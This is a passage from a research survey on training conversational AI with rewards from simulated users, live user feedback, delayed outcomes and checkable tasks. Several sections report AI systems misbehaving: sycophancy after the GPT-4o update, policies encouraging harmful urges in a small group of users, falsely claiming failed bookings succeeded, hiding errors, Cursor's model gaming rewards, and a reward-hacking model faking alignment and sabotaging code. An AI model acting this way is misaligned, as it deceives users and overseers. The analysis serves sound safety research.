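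They ran the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and chose 18 tasks, three at each level of success from zero out of five to five out of five. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants. The gap was larger at some levels. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0%.

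The way the researchers selected the tasks probably explains part of the first difference. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. Some tasks in the "0%" group were therefore easier than they looked, and a new set of simulated runs would probably have gone better too. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

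The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Simulated results were also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points across the difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Among younger participants, the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

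The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulators and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was responsible for 40.0% of the failures with simulators and 62.2% of those with people. An agent trained with simulators would therefore get less practice at noticing when a customer has misunderstood something or left out part of a request, the kinds of mistakes that led to most of the failures with people.

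### Simulators that break their instructions

A simulator can also fail in a more basic way, by not following its instructions. Jain and Sandhu tested this on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. Seven models took turns as the customer, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several criteria for each task from the customer's private instructions, then judged whether the customer had met them. A conversation counted as faithful only if the customer met every criterion.

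This measures how well the simulated user follows its instructions rather than how realistic it is. A simulated user that gives its phone number before anyone asks, as a real customer might, would fail a criterion if its instructions said to wait.

Changing only the simulated customer raised the agent's average success rate from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken its instructions. In one, a customer with a faulty phone falsely claimed to have turned off airplane mode, and the agent still received full marks.

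The most common violation was giving information too early. One telecoms customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. On average, giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about four points, so a trainer watching the reward would hardly notice it. But in successful conversations with such customers, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. Reinforcing those conversations could teach an agent that it rarely needs to ask, a habit like the one Li and colleagues trained against.

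The true rate of violations may be higher. In the telecoms tasks, a program checked whether the customer had carried out certain required actions. It found 54 conversations where the customer had missed one, and Claude Opus 4.8 had marked every criterion as met in 23 of them.

### Whether a person would rely on the answer

All these customer-service studies use tasks with a definite outcome. For advice, a simulated user would also have to react realistically to how certain the chatbot sounds. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this against an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the full answer or look the matter up themselves.

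People relied on answers about college mathematics 90.1% of the time when the answers began with strongly confident wording and 14.6% of the time when the wording was unsure. Of two small models simulating users, Qwen2.5-7B relied on the confident answers 5.2% of the time, and Phi-3.5-mini relied on the unsure ones 83.3% of the time. A policy rewarded for winning these simulated users' trust would learn from Qwen2.5-7B that sounding confident hardly helps, and from Phi-3.5-mini that it can sound unsure and lose little trust.

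Larger models and a more careful way of asking gave better results, but the best model's rates still differed from people's by 22.5 points on average. Newer models might do better, since Wang and Hu used only open models with at most 72 billion parameters. They also had to reconstruct some details of the original experiment.

### From simulated users to people

Even an unrealistic simulator might produce a policy that people like better. To find out, researchers would have to train a policy on simulated users and test it on real ones, because comparing simulators with people can't answer the question.

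Jain and Sandhu propose part of such an experiment, which is to compare policies trained against more and less faithful simulators. For RLVER, people could talk to the versions of the model from before and after training, without knowing which was which. With 200 conversations for each version, researchers could estimate the difference in the share of satisfied people to within about ten percentage points. Paying participants at Akbulut and colleagues' rate would cost about $3,500.

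## Can real users supply the reward?

With real users, a trainer doesn't have to guess how a person would react. Simulated users often get this wrong, usually by reacting too generously. The trainer still has to turn the real reaction into a number. Ruth's conversation could provide four kinds of evidence.

| Signal | Example | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Ruth clicks thumbs-up under the explanation of her contract | Within seconds | Errors she can't see, and the views of people who don't click |
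| Next message | She asks again when the two years begin | Within minutes | Unspoken approval, and faults she hasn't noticed |
| Use of the result | She sends the email without changing it | Minutes to days | Whether the email was good, since she may send a poor one |
| Later outcome | A year on, she is glad she moved | Months or years | How the other choice would have turned out |

Explicit ratings are the easiest feedback to use, but *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes that real users are often reluctant to give them. Using the user's next message as feedback instead requires no extra effort from the user.

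### What engineers said next

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) reports on 125,528 conversations between senior software engineers at the team's company and a coding assistant they used for daily work. The conversations contained 535,737 rounds, each with one message from the engineer and the assistant's complete response. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds.

A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, labelled each of the engineers' messages as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the assistant's previous response. It had to cite the words that supported the label and choose neutral when in doubt. Its instructions covered many awkward cases:

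- "Okay", followed by an unrelated task, is neutral.
- A request that builds on something the assistant wrote is positive.
- An error message is negative if it came from running the assistant's code, but neutral if the assistant had asked for it to diagnose a problem.
- A message with both praise and a complaint about an error is negative.

The judge also recorded whether each verdict was reasonable. If an engineer approved code with an obvious bug, the label was positive but unreasonable, and the instructions ruled out using it as a good example.

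Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. With one opening request per conversation, that makes about 82,000 complaints and 14,000 approvals. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next request. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution, such as code that crashed, and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests.

The Qwen Team takes these labels to be reliable, partly because the judge rated 98.9% of the engineers' verdicts as reasonable. The share of negative rounds was also higher in failed conversations (60.8%) than in successful ones (7.6%). But the same model rated the verdicts and labeled which conversations had failed, so the figures mainly show that its labels are consistent with one another. A better check would be to have other engineers label a sample without seeing the model's answers.

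### Learning from approved and rejected stretches

The simplest way to train on such conversations is to imitate everything the assistant wrote. The Qwen Team compared this with two methods that use the verdicts. One imitates approved passages a little more strongly (a weight of 1.2) and rejected ones a little less (0.8). The other, Span-KTO, makes rejected passages less likely.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is an earlier method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. Span-KTO applies it to *spans*, stretches of a conversation that received a single verdict. For each stretch, it calculates how much training has changed the stretch's probability:

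r = sum over all tokens of (log p_new − log p_old)

Here p_old comes from a frozen copy of the model made before training. The method compares r with z, a running average over recent stretches, and adjusts the model to reduce a loss:

loss for an approved stretch = −σ(β(r − z))

loss for a rejected stretch = −σ(−β(r − z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.01 in the best runs, controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference between r and z. Suppose z is 10 and r is 30 for an approved stretch. Its loss is −σ(0.2), or −0.55. Raising r to 130 would reduce the loss to −0.77, so training makes the stretch more likely. For a rejected stretch, the same change would increase the loss from −0.45 to −0.23, so training makes it less likely. The curve flattens far from the average, which limits the effect of stretches that the model already strongly favors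 or avoids. The model simply imitates the neutral stretches.

On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. On Aone-bench, an internal set of software tasks, Span-KTO solved 28.1% and plain imitation 14.8%. Both methods involve training, so the differences measure what the verdicts added, not the total improvement over the starting model.

The 59.8% is the best result from three values of β tried on the same benchmark, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. The other two values gave 57.6% and 56.4%, still above imitation. On OctoBench, a test of following detailed instructions in coding tasks, Span-KTO scored 67.4% and imitation 62.3%. The reweighting method reached 67.0%, so nearly all of that gain was possible without training the model to make any passage less likely.

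Ignoring the rejected passages altogether reduced the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because a response with one serious bug can still contain a lot of competent work. The Qwen Team argues that reweighting falls short because it can change only how strongly the model imitates a passage, not whether it learns to imitate or avoid it. That doesn't explain why ignoring rejected passages hurt while making them less likely helped. Some of the difference may be chance, since the scores didn't change steadily with the weight. A weight of 0.8 gave 44.4%, but 0.5 gave 35.1%.

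### How faithful are users as verifiers?

The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers because the work is checked against their own intent. It also considers them relatively robust because they judge whether the work is useful. The study gives the first claim some support. Engineers' verdicts improved results on tests that played no part in those verdicts, so the verdicts must have contained information about correct code.

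These users were unusually well placed to judge, though, because they were experts and could run the code. An engineer who pastes in a crash report is passing on a result that a program produced. Ruth has no such test for the chatbot's reading of her contract.

A model also acted as a verifier. It interpreted the engineers' replies and could overrule an approval it judged mistaken. It could look for a bug in code, but with advice on whether to change jobs, it would have to guess whether Ruth was right to be pleased, which brings back the problems of model judges.

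The claim about robustness remains untested because the Qwen Team trained on a fixed set of past conversations. The policy could not try new responses on engineers and be trained further towards whatever pleased them. OpenAI had already used approval from a much larger and less specialised group of users as a reward.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

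OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data was, had together weakened the main reward holding sycophancy in check.

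We therefore can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from ratings. That would require comparing the same model trained with and without them, and OpenAI didn't publish such a comparison.

The failure to stop the release is more informative. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI put the users' approval first. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. The trial measured approval, which the update had also trained on, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would look like an improvement. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials go well, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

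Later studies help explain the users' reaction. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but not significantly more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

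In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. The version with no special instructions didn't differ significantly from the sycophantic versions. Ratings may therefore penalize added objectivity more than they reward added flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real user ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with the potential to weaken a person's own judgment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is a correlation, and people who seek such conversations may rate more generously. But rewarding thumbs-up in training would reinforce those conversations either way.

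### Learning whom to manipulate

A model may also learn to treat people differently according to what wins their approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct through repeated rounds of KTO, with other language models playing the users and giving the feedback. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded encouragement to act on those urges, and the rest rewarded sound advice.

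Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A random sample of 150 conversations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such user (1 − 0.98^150), but these users would hardly change an average score. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

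The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on the standard tests, making the model look safer than it was. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but not always. In a second setting, where a booking tool failed, the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped making this claim and instead began to talk people out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

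Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent most real users, and they designed the settings so that harmful replies earned the most approval. The study shows that a policy can find and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. They also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

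### What the user can't see

The false booking claim worked because users couldn't see the tool's error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the user judges it by.

An example with invented numbers helps show why training might favor hiding errors. The installation works half the time. The user values a success at 6, a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt at 0. On average, an assistant that shows its errors is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 to the user, and one that hides them is worth (6 − 6)/2 = 0.

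But an empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant tried and failed when the log is empty, they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. They then value the assistant that hides errors at (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7 and the honest one still at 1, so training on this user's opinion rewards hiding errors. The honest assistant gets the higher value only if the user thinks the chance of a failure behind an empty log is more than two thirds.

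Lang and colleagues' general result follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, people must overestimate it more than they do the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which an assistant sacrifices real value to make its good work visible, perhaps by filling the log with detail nobody wants. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

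One remedy is to include the user's beliefs in the calculation. This found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases, while ordinary training found it in none. However, the trainer must know what each user would infer from each log. Even perfect knowledge of this may not be enough, since Lang and colleagues show that different goals can sometimes produce exactly the same feedback. A trainer could instead pay for full inspections of a few rollouts and combine them with many cheap ratings.

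### Training on live conversations

Both of those papers date from 2024, when the evidence came from simulations and small examples. Since then, at least one company has described training a product on its customers' reactions as they come in. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor, a code-editor company, does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens from its use, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. A full cycle takes about five hours, and feedback on a suggested edit usually arrives within an hour.

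In a randomized comparison among users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company reported these figures itself, without margins of error. Both measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's trial. For example, a faulty edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed the bug.

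Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the rate of edits and changed the reward. Ruth's chatbot needs to ask good questions, but it could also learn to ask questions just to avoid a penalty.

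Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible when the hack annoys people, but users offer little protection against flattery, which they tend to like, or errors they can't see. The clarifying-questions example doesn't fully support the argument either, since Cursor caught the hack through monitoring rather than complaints.

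Cursor's main safeguard is to run each new version through a set of tests before releasing it. That should catch a drop in coding ability, but it would catch manipulation only if someone had written a test for it. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss privacy, which matters because the conversations can contain a company's unpublished code. Cursor may have protections that the article doesn't mention.

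*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, training on a fixed collection of real conversations. It adapts a model to individual users based on their replies and longer history. The method outperformed strong alternatives for those users. The paper lists safer reward models and privacy-preserving personalization as future work, and predicts large gains from live training. A long personal history makes safety and privacy more pressing, because it can reveal sensitive details and a policy can learn from it how to win over a particular person.

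### Rewarding later outcomes

Later outcomes are closest to what people want, but trainers often replace them with signals that arrive sooner. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for well-being, warns that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. If the reward is how long Ruth keeps talking, a policy can earn a high reward by agreeing with her and keeping the decision open. If she returns every evening, the chatbot could be useful, or it could have made her more anxious.

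Advertisers face similar delays, because customers may buy long after seeing an advertisement. *DMRL* (2026) uses past experiments to learn how early reactions predict long-term results, then estimates a long-term reward from the early reactions to a new change. The same method could work for advice if the early signal were well chosen. Whether Ruth follows the advice would be a poor signal, since most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial followed the advice they received, with no measurable benefit to their well-being. Training can also break the link between the early signal and the long-term result, for instance if a policy learns to make people feel decisive without helping them decide well.

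*RLHS* (2025) tries to shorten the wait by simulating what happens after the conversation. The person giving feedback sees the likely consequences before rating the reply. In a human study, participants give one rating right after the conversation and another after learning how things turned out. The difference shows how much the first rating depended on not knowing the outcome. The method depends on the simulated consequences being realistic, and a purchase is easier to simulate realistically than a change of job.

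For forecasts, a trainer can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) gives a model only the information available before an event, asks for a prediction, and rewards it according to the actual result. This works because the model's predictions can't affect past events, but advice can affect the outcome it would be judged on. A record of someone who took a new job in 2024 shows how that choice turned out, but not what would have happened if a chatbot had persuaded her to stay in her old one.

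An agent's decisions can also affect which outcomes get recorded. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys stock for a shop. If the shelves are empty, the sales records don't show the customers who left without buying anything. A client that receives too little may not reduce its orders until weeks later. An agent rewarded for matching recorded sales could keep ordering too little, because its own shortages make demand look low.

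## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to conversation?

Trainers would have less need for rubrics, simulated users and live feedback if a model could learn to converse well from maths and code alone. Learning to plan a proof might help the model plan a reply to Ruth, and learning to catch its own arithmetic mistakes might help it notice that it has misread her contract. Trainers would still need a way to test conversation, but they wouldn't need a verifier to train the model on it.

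In the best experiment so far, training on maths raised chat scores, but by much less than training on chat did. Bad habits learned on checkable tasks can also carry over to conversation.

### Planning before a reply

The most common explanation for transfer is that RLVR teaches general habits. Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, trying alternatives and revisiting mistakes. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether such reasoning helps with open-ended requests. They trained each of their Llama and Qwen models twice, once with private reasoning before the reply and once without. Training used about 7,500 real user prompts, and a reward model scored the replies.

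With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat tests, compared with 35.8 without it. Reasoning improved chat scores in all four models that first imitated examples of the required format. It improved creative writing and recall of obscure facts in three of the four, but lowered scores on a general-knowledge test in three. After training, a Llama model also began listing the constraints in a request and refining its plan.

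So planning can help with conversation when the reward depends on the quality of the reply. This doesn't show that planning learned in maths would help, because these models were trained on chat, and most were first trained to imitate reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The 2025 study of maths training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most models that did well in maths had not improved on other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

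The released models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran their own comparison by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, including its thinking, and another received GRPO rewards for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
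| CoQA (a series of questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

Both methods taught maths, but imitation did serious damage elsewhere. Reinforcement learning avoided the damage and brought some gains.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in maths. This index is 29% for the reinforcement-learning model on the four non-maths tests in the table. Without CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start, it would be about 5%.

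The low scores also raise doubts about what the tests measured. HaluEval's questions usually have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model mostly failed to answer in the expected form. Some of the gains from reinforcement learning could come from better formatting. CoQA also isn't open conversation, because its questions have short, known answers.

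Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation because it changes the model less. In maths, reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many unrelated words. But one of their measures of internal change doesn't fit this explanation well. It was nearly the same on the non-reasoning tests for reinforcement learning (36.9) and the imitation model in the table (38.2), although their average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. Even if the explanation is right, a small change would mostly explain how the model keeps old skills rather than how it gains new ones.

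### Maths and chat training compared

In *Where and What to Reward?*, a newer experiment, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open requests directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the source of the prompts and the reward. The "web" prompts are questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering.

| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
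|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary RLVR on maths achieved 45% of the gain that chat training did, and on Arena-Hard it achieved 71%. That is substantial transfer for a model that was never trained on open requests. But more checkable data didn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many checkable prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

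Chat performance depended on both the reward and the prompts. Replacing the answer check with a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with maths prompts and 12.7 with web prompts. Correct replies to a maths problem differ little in quality, so training with a reward model helps less there.

Chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did, except on the hardest contest problems, where the AIME average was 11.7 after chat training and 14.3 after maths training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on preferences may already give correct reasoning higher scores. Both kinds of training may also bring out abilities the base model already had, as random rewards seemed to do for Qwen2.5-Math. RLVER's training on simulated emotions had little effect on maths or code, but it started from an instruction-trained model.

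The chat gains are also hard to interpret because the base model started out weak. A model that hasn't learned to answer requests can improve a lot by staying on topic and finishing its reply. That may explain part of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9, though training the model to imitate 5,000 conversations left the score at 2.6.

Language models judged both chat tests, so the advantage of chat training may partly reflect preferences that the reward model and the judges share. Length and formatting don't explain the advantage, because the Arena-Hard scores adjusted for both were still 77.0 for chat training and 62.8 for maths training.

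### Comparisons that mix in other training

Many claims about how RLVR affects conversation are based on weaker comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that reasoning models still go through a lot of RLHF. If a released reasoning model gives better advice than its predecessor, either kind of training could be responsible.

The same problem affects evidence against transfer. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their own models scored 10 to 25 points higher on chat and writing than well-known maths models. But several of the maths models had been trained to imitate another model's solutions, the method that did so much damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Bhaskar and colleagues' models had also been trained on real user requests.

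Results on creative writing are especially hard to interpret. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares versions of the same models from different stages of training and finds that later versions write more predictable stories. Those stages include imitation and preference training, so RLVR isn't necessarily what makes a reasoning model's stories predictable. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) studies rewards for word association, a checkable task closer to writing. After training, the creative-writing scores of three models rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

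The starting model matters too. A finished chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell after Pyatkin and colleagues trained it on checkable constraints, whereas a base model's score rose after Yin and colleagues trained it with RLVR on maths. The rewards also differed, so the starting model may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

A clean test would start with three copies of one finished chat model. One would train on maths problems with rewards for correct answers, another on chat with a reward model, and the third on the same maths problems with random rewards, to detect gains that don't depend on correctness. All three would use the same algorithm, number of updates, and limits on reply length and reasoning, and would get no further training afterwards. People would then compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and experts would check the facts.

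Yin and colleagues controlled the training well, but they mainly used base models and did not include a run with random rewards. None of these experiments tests personal advice or open dialogue over several turns. Li and colleagues found that training on problems split across messages carried over to database tasks, but those tasks have checkable answers.

### New kinds of answer

A model can transfer its skill to a new kind of answer without getting better at conversation. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) created about 249,000 graduate-level maths and physics problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. After training on these, Qwen3-4B-Base also improved on problems with numerical answers, from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME 2024, and on multiple-choice questions, from 18.1% to 43.6% on GPQA-Diamond.

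They then wrote problems on the same subjects with other kinds of answer and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

| Answers in training | Mathematical objects | GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | AIME 2024 (numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Numbers | 27.3 | 43.5 | 27.0 |
| Multiple choice | 25.0 | 29.3 | 17.7 |

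Training on multiple-choice questions gave the worst results even on a multiple-choice test. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to work backwards from the options instead of deriving an answer. Larger models also seem to rely on the options. When the researchers removed the options from a set of maths and engineering questions, OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. Methods that turn open tasks into choices between two replies may have the same weakness.

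All three kinds of problem have a correct answer, so the results show that reasoning can transfer between answer formats, but not that it transfers to conversations with no correct answer.

### Problems that are hard to check

Complex answers are also harder to check, because the same formula can be written in many ways. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three verifiers for training on their new problems. A rule-based checker raised the trained model's overall average from 13.3 to 16.3, and a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, raised it to 31.8. A small model built for checking answers lowered it to 9.5, even though it had agreed with people on 82.7% of a set of disputed cases. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with them on 95.2%.

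The team also tried training without reference answers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge answers from the much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer right or wrong, and the judge earned a reward for matching its label. The team then trained the policy on the judge's scores. The table shows the policy's average score on five maths competitions after this training. Its average beforehand was 35.2.

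| Training problems | Standard reward | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, with reference answers | 39.6 (rule) | 40.9 |
| Easy to check, without them | 37.3 (reward model) | 41.2 |
| Hard to check, with reference answers | 35.7 (rule) | 43.2 |
| Hard to check, without them | 36.0 (reward model) | 43.4 |

The judge helped most on the problems that rules couldn't grade, and it worked as well without reference answers as with them. Not needing reference answers would make many more problems usable for training.

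The judge had to be stronger than the policy and exposed to the policy's mistakes. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained on its own answers, the policy scored 37.8, slightly below the 38.8 it reached with the same judge before that training. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on another model's answers also gave worse results (40.4 or 41.1) than one with no extra training (41.9).

Aggarwal and colleagues present the method as a single recipe for checkable and uncheckable tasks, but they didn't test the trained judge on uncheckable ones. For chat, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 real user prompts and had an untrained copy of the same model compare pairs of replies. Training raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.5 to 43.9, about the same as training with the better of two reward models (43.0). Its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 6.9 to 14.7, but training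 with the other reward model raised it to 15.8.

These gains came from training on chat, so they aren't evidence of transfer from maths. They also don't show what a strong judge could do for conversation. Training such a judge in the same way would require someone to label replies to people like Ruth as better or worse, and if a larger model did this, its labels would be opinions rather than facts.

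### When cheating carries over

Bad habits learned on coding tasks can spread to other tasks. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those rewards. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code when working as an agent.

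Later RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. If Ruth's chatbot had the same problem, a test made up of friendly conversations would miss it.

Three remedies worked in Anthropic's study. One was to prevent the cheating, and another was to use a wider range of situations in the later safety training. The third was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread in the same way, possibly because cheating with permission doesn't teach the model to be deceptive in general.

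*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that misbehaviour in its tests rose clearly once a model learned to cheat, and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned. That comparison alone can't prove cheating was the cause, because the runs may have differed in other ways. The results for inoculation prompting are stronger evidence, since models trained with such prompts scored about as well as models that never cheated.

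The paper also tried to get the same protection without the prompts, by first training a model on synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model took on this belief, expressing it when questioned directly, defending it in debate and describing its own cheating more favourably. But the documents didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Asking a model what it thinks of cheating is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave after learning to cheat.

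## What would a verifier for conversation have to show?

The Qwen Team requires a reward to be scalable, faithful and robust, but doesn't specify what result would show that a reward lacks these properties, so it is easy to claim them for a new reward. The table turns the three requirements into six tests that a reward could fail.

| Requirement | Test | The reward fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | People with no part in the training compare replies | They don't tend to prefer the replies it scores higher |
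| Faithfulness | Researchers repeat this for different topics, languages and kinds of user | Agreement drops to chance for any of them |
| Faithfulness | Researchers contact users again weeks later | Users liked the conversations but are no better off |
| Robustness | People keep comparing replies as training continues | Their preference falls while the reward rises |
| Robustness | Attackers search for bad replies that earn high rewards | They find some, and find more after repairs |
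| Scalability | Researchers add up the cost of scoring one rollout | A full training run would cost too much |

### People outside the training loop

Most experiments on open-ended replies use a stronger language model as the gold measure, but a policy can also learn to get high scores from that model with bad replies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge and measured its progress with a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The policy scored very well with both because it had learned to refuse requests in a way that led judges to rate the refusal as correct. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, though a person who had asked for a story would have noticed that it hadn't written one.

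Adding a different kind of judge doesn't solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic judge with human labels from seven benchmarks. On criteria scored along a scale, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

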